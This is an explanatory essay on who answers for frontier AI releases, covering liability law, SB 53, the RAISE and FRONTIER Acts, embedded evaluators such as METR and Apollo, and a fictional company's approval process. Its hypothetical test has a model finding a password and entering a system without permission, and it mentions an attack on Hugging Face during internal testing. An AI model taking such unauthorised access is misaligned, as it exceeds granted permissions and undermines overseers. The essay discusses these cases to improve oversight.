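Even if the jury had convicted Forkner, he would have been punished for only one of the decisions behind the crashes. He did not design MCAS, choose to let it rely on one sensor, or set Boeing's commercial aims. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so managers well above him had a strong interest in how regulators classified the changes.

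Boeing itself agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and most of the money went to airlines. Prosecutors stated in the agreement that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle SEC claims that he had misled investors after the crashes. He neither admitted nor denied the claims.

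This doesn't show that Boeing's executives committed a crime. Convicting someone of fraud requires proof that they meant to deceive, and such proof is easiest to find in the messages of people who handle the details. Senior people often know less, partly because their staff summarise matters for them. A prosecution can fail even when the law singles out the chief executive. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, an American hospital company, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with certifying false accounts. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

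The junior engineer in our fictional company, who logged the February incident as minor, would be easy to blame for the same reason. Her name is next to that label in the records. The chief executive's decision to allow only three weeks for testing may have done more harm, but it would look like ordinary scheduling.

The British regime partly solves this problem. A regulator only needs to prove that a senior manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure, not that she knew about it, so ignorance is a weaker defence. In the TSB case, the fine reached Abarca, an executive with real authority over the project. But the directors had approved a process in which they relied on one paragraph from him instead of the evidence about their most important supplier, and his fine gave them no direct reason to read more next time.

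### Who really pays

Companies commonly indemnify their executives, which means promising to cover their legal costs and damages. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can pay when the company can't. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid out of their own pockets.

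Insurance can make the defensive approver from the previous section less cautious. She stood to lose *D* = 100 points after a disaster and *L* = 1 point for a delay, so the highest risk she would accept was *L*/*D*, or 1%. If insurance covers a share *k* of her disaster loss, that limit rises to *L*/((1 − *k*)*D*), which is 5% with 80% cover.

Most of what an approver fears is harder to insure against. Insurance can't restore her reputation or keep her out of prison, and insurers generally exclude deliberate fraud. British regulators also forbid financial firms to pay or insure the regulators' fines on individuals, although insurance can cover legal defence costs. A fine of £81,620 that the manager has to pay himself may therefore worry his colleagues more than a far larger sum that an insurer pays.

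Some protection is reasonable because, without it, capable people may refuse the job or block every release that carries any risk to themselves. Insurers could in principle also make companies safer by charging careless ones more. But Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed people in the industry for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* and found that insurers did very little to monitor how the companies they covered were run.

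### What AI developers would have to do without

The results from banking and accounting depend on institutions that took decades to build, such as a regulator with enough staff and knowledge to question individuals. The Prudential Regulation Authority handled 1,360 applications to appoint senior managers in the year to September 2020. It had never formally rejected one, but firms withdrew 98, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. Governments have far less experience of supervising frontier AI, as the confusion over Claude Fable 5 showed.

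AI developers also lack an agreed standard of reasonable conduct. The regulator could tell Abarca that his behaviour fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer because banks had long been moving computer systems and there were detailed rules on supervising suppliers. It is much harder to say what a reasonable head of evaluations would do. Experts might disagree, for example, about whether skipping long unsupervised runs for lack of time is negligent or normal. If lawmakers make AI executives personally liable before anyone settles such questions, courts may have to rely on what other developers do, and executives would be safest copying their competitors.

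Existing rules can help where a regulated firm uses AI. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, explains that British regulators considered a separate duty for AI and decided against it. The senior manager in charge of a business area already answers for the AI used there. If a bank's model treats borrowers unfairly, the head of lending must be able to show she oversaw it properly. This works because regulators already know what good lending looks like, but that knowledge doesn't tell them how carefully the model's developer should have tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

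Feedback on frontier AI releases is also weaker than in auditing or banking. Auditors sign reports every year for thousands of companies, so researchers can look for small changes in the accounts and regulators can inspect a sample of each partner's work. TSB's customers noticed the failed migration within hours. A developer may release only a few frontier models a year, so even if personal responsibility made approvers more careful, any drop in serious accidents could take many years to detect.

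The responsibilities map is the easiest part to copy, since a developer can publish who decides, who advises and who owns each risk without waiting for a regulator. It wouldn't have prevented the failure at TSB, but it would remove much of the confusion over who approved Astra. Penalties are harder to transfer. The New England bankers could lose enough of their own wealth to matter both to them and to their creditors. OpenAI's framework addresses losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than any fine on an executive could cover, so a penalty would have to work by making the executive more careful before the release.

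## What does the law ask of individuals at AI developers?

As of December 2026, the laws on frontier AI require very little of individuals. They place their duties on the company, which pays the penalties for violations. California's law, New York's law and the main federal bill don't require any executive to certify that a model is safe to release. Individuals are more exposed under older, general laws. For example, shareholders can sue directors who ignored clear warnings, and prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly lies to federal officials.

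### State laws that bind the company

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties are in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the governance practices that make sure staff follow these procedures.

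A developer can satisfy both requirements without naming anyone. It has to describe a review, but it doesn't have to give the reviewer power to stop a release.

The law has more effect on release decisions through the duty to follow the framework. If a company promised that its risk officer would approve every release, and the chief executive launched a model without asking her, the company would be breaking the law as well as its own rules. This gives staff a stronger argument against such a launch. It also gives the company a reason to promise less, since a framework that only requires "senior leaders" to review the evidence is much harder to break.

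California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose our fictional head of policy tells the public that the filters are strong. She believes it, but the safeguards lead knows that testers got past them in an afternoon. The statement is the company's, so a court might have to decide whose good faith counts.

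The penalties in *California § 22757.15* (2025) apply to the large developer. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the section, according to a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

New York's law is very similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer must give the state the names of three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. That person doesn't need any say over releases, so the developer could choose someone like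 our fictional head of policy.

The main penalties in the New York text apply only to a large frontier developer, which must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. In practice this means a company rather than an employee, even though the text defines a "person" to include an individual. The text also leaves the developer free to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, such as a customer who misused the model or perhaps one of its own engineers.

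Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, instead proposed that independent bodies certify AI models and that developers who obtained a certificate get some protection from injury lawsuits.

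### Europe's code on who should hold which job

The European Union is more specific about individuals. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the safety and security chapter, companies commit to allocating responsibility for systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole.

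The Code divides this responsibility into four parts. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk. Executives who run the relevant parts of the business, such as the head of research or product, are responsible for the risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. Internal or external auditors check whether these arrangements are adequate.

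The executive who monitors risk must not also run the research or product work that creates it. In our fictional company, the head of product could own the risk of the new model and the head of risk could monitor it. This separation addresses a difficulty under Anthropic's old policy, when the Responsible Scaling Officer might have had to criticise a release they had approved.

The Code doesn't make any of these people personally liable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

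### The FRONTIER Act and its one criminal offence

The most important American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had. The biggest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

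One clause in the bill comes close to requiring an accountable person. It requires the auditor to examine the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. The word "empowerment" is useful because an auditor could ask whether a risk officer has ever stopped anything. But the bill doesn't say how much power is enough, and no penalty applies merely because the officer has none.

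The people who must sign work outside the developer. The lead auditor certifies the results of the annual audit. The verification organisation's lead partner certifies that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. The developer has to reply to that report, but none of its executives has to sign the reply.

The verification organisation would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The organisation could still lose its licence. The immunity is understandable, since few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the partner who signs the report on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate would work for an organisation that faces little risk of liability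 to victims. The bill gives the annual auditor no such immunity.

Individuals could face prison under the section on emergency orders, which would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and helps the developer carry on the forbidden activity. Each could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

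Any person who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, also commits a crime. The punishment is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The bill doesn't define "person", but the general definition in federal law includes individuals as well as companies, and the prison term can apply only to individuals.

Suppose the secretary suspends our fictional company's model, and the chief executive tells his staff to keep it running for one valuable customer. Prosecutors could charge him for directing the violation. They could also charge an engineer who knew about the suspension order and kept the model running, though she might argue that she reasonably relied on the company's lawyers, who told her the order didn't cover that customer.

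The same chief executive would risk nothing under this section for approving the launch, however careless he had been. The offence requires an order, and the secretary issues one only after deciding that the danger is imminent. The threat of prison should therefore make executives obey the government, but it gives them little reason to read a safety report more carefully before a release.

The bill specifies who decides in government more clearly than who decides at the developer. It gives final authority over emergency orders to the commerce secretary, who must consult an under secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. A final order must state its factual basis and main reasons in writing. If a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5 arose under this section, Anthropic would at least know from the order what it had to fix.

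Congress had not passed the bill by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December. Instead, Trahan announced on 19 November that she was changing one of the bill's most disputed parts, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Her version would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later she had not released its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

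*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. A new version of the bill could keep, drop or expand the criminal offence.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. We can't infer the company's view of the criminal offence from that support.

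A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

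### Six signatures and no penalty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to controlling risks internally, bringing in outside auditors and having a board committee oversee safety. Each layer is supposed to catch what the one before it missed, so the auditor checks the company's own controls and the directors hear about the controls and the audit.

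The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". A chief executive who ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps difficult questions from journalists.

The signatures could still be useful, because a chief executive who has personally promised an outside audit will find it harder to blame a subordinate if the audit doesn't happen. But the promise concerns the company's general arrangements. None of the six leaders certified anything about a particular model, so the accord doesn't establish who should answer for a bad release.

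| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Who carries the duty | What the company must assign or sign | Who can face a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | The company that signs | Four kinds of responsibility for risk | The company, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force | The company | No named person; it must describe its governance | The company, up to $1 million |
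| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The company | Three named contacts | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; sponsor rewriting it | The company, plus anyone who knowingly helps it defy an emergency order | Named contacts; outside assessors sign reports | The company; individuals only over emergency orders |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | The six companies | Their leaders signed the accord itself | Nobody |
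| Delaware duty of oversight | In force | Directors and officers | A working system for reporting problems | Directors and officers, if shareholders sue |

### What directors and officers already owe

The last row of the table comes from Delaware law, which governs what the directors of OpenAI's business and Anthropic owe their companies, because both are Delaware corporations. These directors have a duty of oversight, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after employees were accused of making illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He also called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

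Holding directors liable is difficult because carelessness isn't enough. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, they must have known they weren't doing their job. A director who reads an honest safety report, misjudges it and supports the launch has not broken the duty of oversight, even if the result is a disaster. Courts dismiss most of these lawsuits before the shareholders who sued can question any witnesses.

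Some claims do get further. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important risk, but the board had no committee for it and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue. Two years later, a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

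These cases should worry a board that hears about frontier models only once a quarter, after their release. Dangerous capabilities are at least as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream company. OpenAI's directors have a good defense against the claim that they had no oversight system at all, because they have a Safety and Security Committee. They would find it harder to show that they responded properly to any warnings the committee received.

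In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers have a duty of oversight too, usually limited to their own area. A chief security officer who learned of a serious problem and deliberately kept it from the chief executive could therefore be personally liable. The junior engineer in our fictional company could not, because she isn't an officer and honestly believed the incident was minor.

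This duty has two large gaps. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company, so if criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the patients could not sue under this duty. Delaware judges also distinguish breaking the law from taking business risks. In 2009 a court dismissed most of the claims against Citigroup's directors, including the claim that they should have foreseen its losses on risky mortgages. Judges could see releasing a dangerous but legal model as the same kind of misjudgement.

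SB 53 may narrow the second gap. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so directors who knew that executives were ignoring it would be tolerating illegal conduct. The lawsuit that followed might then matter more than the state penalty of $1 million. Nobody has tested this argument in court against an AI developer.

### Employees who report a danger

Directors rely on others to warn them of dangers. An analysis for the California Legislature lists stronger protection for employees who report safety violations among the main purposes of *California SB 53* (2025). A developer may not punish a protected employee who reports, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate.

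California already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed to be illegal conduct. SB 53 adds protection for reporting something dangerous even if it is legal, as many bad release decisions would be.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share these reports with their directors and officers at least once a quarter, except with any director or officer accused in a report. These requirements should make it harder for one manager to decide that a matter is closed, as the managers at Level III did before the Challenger launch. They also create a record that shareholders could later use to show what the board knew.

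The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Our fictional safeguards lead qualifies, but a salesman who noticed a customer using the model to plan an attack probably would not. The late amendments also removed contractors, so this part of the law does not protect outside evaluators, even though developers hire them to find these risks.

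Federal whistleblower protection is weaker. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, lists whistleblower protections on its contents page, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that they covered employees. The FRONTIER Act has no such section. It would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to the government. An employee could use this route, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it.

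Two narrower bills could fill the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that the committee had not considered amendments or voted on it. In October 2026, three members of Congress introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). This bill would cover far more kinds of employer than the first, including most AI developers.

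The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. These rules protect contractors as well as employees.

### Should executives be personally liable?

In October 2026, Fortune published *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), which argues for going much further. Tsetis wrote that running a food supplement company kept him awake at night because he was legally responsible for what customers swallowed. He thinks AI executives should have the same worry. They can make billions from a decision that endangers everyone else, he says, while any penalty falls on the company and becomes "just another line item".

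Tsetis would hold executives liable if they released a system they knew to be seriously dangerous, underfunded their safety teams, ignored warnings or hid problems from regulators. He doesn't want to punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he could gain or lose money from such a law. Stricter rules could slow these companies down, but he also argues that personal liability would make customers trust them.

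His complaint about company penalties is fair for the state laws. A $1 million penalty in New York would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company the law treats as large. His complaint is less convincing for the FRONTIER Act. To count as very large, a developer needs revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. A penalty of $1 million a day would be more than a fifth of the smallest such company's revenue, and the penalty for defying an emergency order could be more than twice its revenue. The largest developers earn far more and could easily absorb the smaller penalty.

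Tsetis also claims that personal liability makes executives hear about problems early. This may have been true at his company, but his proposal could have the opposite effect. If a chief executive is liable only for dangers he knew about, a two-page summary protects him better than the full report. We have already seen people choose not to learn how their decisions would affect others, even when the information was free.

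Under American food and drug law, executives can be guilty of a minor crime if they had the authority to prevent a violation and didn't, even if they knew nothing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined $250. Courts have since imposed harsher sentences, including three months in jail for each of two executives of an egg producer after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Prosecutors didn't claim that the two had known the eggs were contaminated.

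Under such a rule, the chief executive would gain nothing by avoiding the full report. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, so the rule would also spare our fictional compliance director, who had no say over the launch. But it seems harsh to imprison people for something they didn't know about. A clean warehouse is also easier to define than a sufficiently safe model, so an AI executive might not know what he had to prevent.

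The alternative is to hold companies criminally liable. A company can already be guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors don't have to decide which executive deserves the most blame, and the company can't escape by blaming one junior employee. The punishment also falls on the organisation that set the budget and the launch date.

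A court may treat a company as knowing something that no single employee fully knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and held that the jury could add together what different employees knew. If a court applied this to our fictional company, it could combine the engineer's knowledge of the February incident with the safeguards lead's knowledge of the weak filters. This would help with the problem of many hands, because the company could be at fault even when each person had acted reasonably. Other courts have been reluctant to piece together criminal intent in the same way.

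When only the company is liable, the people who made the decision may hardly feel the penalty. Shareholders pay the fine, and the executives who approved the release may have already left with their bonuses. The New England bankers took fewer risks when their own families' money was at stake, which is a good reason to make individuals bear some of the penalty.

Company and personal liability can work together if they cover different things. A company could be liable for the harm its model caused, whoever was to blame, while an executive would be liable only for failing to take reasonable steps within his authority, much as senior bankers are in Britain. Victims would then have someone able to pay them, and nobody would go to prison for an honest mistake. But personal liability would work only if the law or the company had defined the executive's responsibilities before the release.

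## How could a release be organised so that someone answers for it?

A developer can define those responsibilities without waiting for a new law. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly taken from older industries. Each addresses a different failure, such as a danger that nobody is responsible for managing or a board that hears only good news.

### An owner for each danger

If a customer of our fictional company used its model to make a pathogen, the head of evaluations, the safeguards lead and the head of risk could each say that her own part had gone well. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would make one senior manager personally responsible for each risk. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, the organisation that scored twelve developers' safety frameworks.

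The owner's name goes into a risk register that all employees can read. The register also shows how serious the danger is before and after safeguards, which test score should cause alarm, how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that score, and what the owner will do next.

Campos and colleagues want the company to decide in advance which test score is alarming and what protection it requires. In their hypothetical example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test triggers a specified level of security, which is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level, it stops development until it can. This gives the risk owner less room to explain away a bad score the week before a launch. But researchers don't yet have a reliable way to turn a test score into a yearly chance of damage, so she would still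 rely on expert guesses.

An owner who judged her own safeguards would have a reason to judge them leniently. Campos and colleagues therefore add a chief risk officer, who runs the process and challenges the owners but owns no risk herself. A board committee questions senior managers' decisions, because managers chasing short-term targets may ignore dangers that develop more slowly. Most of this work would happen before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a launch date. In our company, people would have argued about long unsupervised tests the previous autumn, while they could still set aside time for them.

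A register of risk owners works less well when a danger falls under two of them. If an AI agent broke into a laboratory's ordering system to buy dangerous material, the owners of the cyber and biological risks might each expect the other to deal with it. Somebody also still has to decide whether to release the model as a whole.

### Auditors who report past management

Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team of employees who check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board rather than the chief executive. The head of this team tells the directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's report to them on how dangerous a model is.

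Internal auditors might find, for example, that the people who trained a model also interpreted its test results. They could sit in on release meetings to see whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. An engineer whose boss had threatened to fire her for raising a concern could take that concern to the auditors without revealing company secrets to outsiders.

Auditors can't read everything, so they are better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. Suppose our company's engineers labelled 50 incidents as minor in February, and an auditor examined ten at random. She would have had a 20% chance of picking the one that mattered. If four of the 50 had been serious, her chance of finding at least one would have been about 60%.

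Schuett acknowledges that auditors would slow releases down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

When Schuett revised his article in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, although he was relying on public information. Some may need one now because, as Campos and colleagues point out, many stock exchanges require listed companies to have internal auditors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so they won't necessarily check a company's tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

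### A named owner and a stop that works

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to settle who decides, and who can refuse, before each important decision. They ask every developer to name a person who owns the decision and the date the arrangement began. They also ask for a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after an objection. The developer would have to show that somebody has used its stop authority or tested it in front of an independent observer, or admit that nobody has done either.

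Before acting, the decision owner records who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, any warning the owner overrode, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone later adds the outcome. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the release going ahead. An outside supervisor reads the whole record, while the public sees a summary that names the owner but not the objectors, so that junior staff can object safely.

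It is important to record an objection before the launch, because a later record can prove only that somebody disagreed, not that the owner knew about the objection while he could still change his mind.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the outside supervisor's team the power to stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

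The developer would also publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team needed to check it. Suppose our company built its model in 200 days and a full review takes 60, but it launched after three weeks of testing. Outsiders could tell from the published times that the company had not waited for a full review. They couldn't conclude that the model was dangerous, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more worried about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts its next model before it has answered important questions about the last one. They want each developer to state in advance which questions it must answer first.

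To support these measures, the four researchers list fifty older ones, including football referees, quarantine for ships, and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They call the list illustrative and say it isn't evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. They didn't test their proposals on a developer. They chose the examples themselves, so we can't use the list to estimate how often similar rules failed. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose that this gives them an interest in the idea.

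### Outsiders with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

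Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic would pay for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement, under which six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were working with its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators have weaker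 terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish information that would help criminals or reveal commercial secrets. An evaluator who has seen that information can tell the public whether the company's conclusions are reasonable.

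One early result suggests that this can work. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording may have been accurate, but it could have reassured readers more than the evidence justified.

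*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it grants. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a quarrel with Anthropic, but it still couldn't assess anything Anthropic stopped showing it.

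OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

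Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction could matter a great deal for finding out who answers for a release. Test results are in files, but an evaluator may learn only from conversations that a manager told an adviser to drop an objection.

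In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that no developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. The terms for METR and Apollo cover what they can see and publish. If METR's team thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it could warn the company and perhaps the public, but the chief executive could still release it.

### Five approvers and a bad result

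After the launch in March, our fictional chief executive stops approving models himself. The form for the next model goes to the head of evaluations, the safeguards lead, the head of risk, the head of product and the general counsel. Once all five have signed, the model goes on sale. The form includes no rule for who decides if they disagree, or for what happens if one of them changes her mind.

All five approvers sign by Thursday for a launch on Tuesday. On Friday morning, an engineer finishes the long unsupervised test that the company skipped last time. In three of 40 runs, the model found a password and used it to enter a system it had no permission to use. She emails the result to all five.

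Each of them has a reason to wait. The safeguards lead deals with misuse by customers, and no customer was involved. The general counsel wants a technical opinion first. The head of risk expects the head of evaluations to withdraw her signature, because her team ran the test, while the head of evaluations thinks judging risk is the head of risk's job. The head of product suspects the test was faulty. Nobody is required to act, and because the form is complete, the model will go on sale on Tuesday unless somebody does.

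The company could use the same people differently and give an outside evaluator more power:

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Leaves it to the five approvers | Owns the decision and signs the reasons for it |
| Head of risk | Approves | Can stop the release alone; reports to the board's safety committee |
| Outside evaluator | Gives advice if asked | Can stop the release alone; runs her own tests |
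| Head of evaluations | Approves | Supplies the evidence, including raw results |
| Safeguards lead | Approves | Owns the risk of misuse by customers |
| Head of product and general counsel | Approve | Give written advice, including any dissent |
| Internal auditor | No such post | Reviews the decision 90 days after launch |

The chief executive is responsible for the decision to release the model because he sets the launch date and the testing budget. If he made the head of product responsible instead, he could keep control of both and leave her with the blame. The head of risk and the outside evaluator rely on different evidence, so one may notice what the other misses, and either can act when the other is away.

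Now the engineer gets the same result on the same Friday. Under rules the company wrote in May, any unauthorised access during a test must be reported straight to the chief executive and both stop holders, with the raw logs, whatever label the engineer gives it. By noon the head of risk has stopped the release for ten working days. She doesn't have to prove the model is dangerous, but she has to say which result worried her and what evidence would satisfy her. The chief executive can argue with her, but he can't launch the model while the stop is in force.

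The head of product writes a dissent that afternoon. She says the testers left the password where any model would find it, and that a delay will lose two large customers. The chief executive must answer her in writing before he decides.

The following week, engineers make the model ask for permission before it uses a password. They repeat the test 200 times without an incident, and the outside evaluator finds nothing wrong in her own tests. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that misbehaved in 1.5% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 runs cleanly. If customers gave such a model 100,000 similar tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,500 times.

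The head of risk lifts the stop because the company has produced the evidence she asked for. The chief executive still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. He releases the model to business customers only, with the password feature switched off, and records his reasons, his answer to the dissent, and what would make him withdraw the model. Ninety days later, the internal auditor asks whether his decision was reasonable given the evidence he had in September, and whether the restrictions worked.

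If the new tests had gone badly, the head of risk could have asked the board's safety committee to extend the stop. She would also have had to record a decision on Friday not to stop the launch. Without that requirement, someone with the power to stop a launch could ignore the engineer's email and leave no more record than the five approvers did.

### What the stop holder needs

If the head of risk owns $10 million of the company's shares and a delay would lower the share price by 3%, stopping the launch would cost her $300,000. So she should have a good fixed salary, with no shares and no bonus that depends on launches or sales. Anthropic already says that its outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

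The head of risk also needs a secure job. OpenAI's safety advisers don't have one, because they depend on the company's leadership to reappoint them every year. The head of risk could instead serve a single four-year term. Only the board's safety committee could dismiss her early, for a serious reason such as misconduct, and the company would have to announce the dismissal. She would get a year's pay when she left, so that she could risk making enemies.

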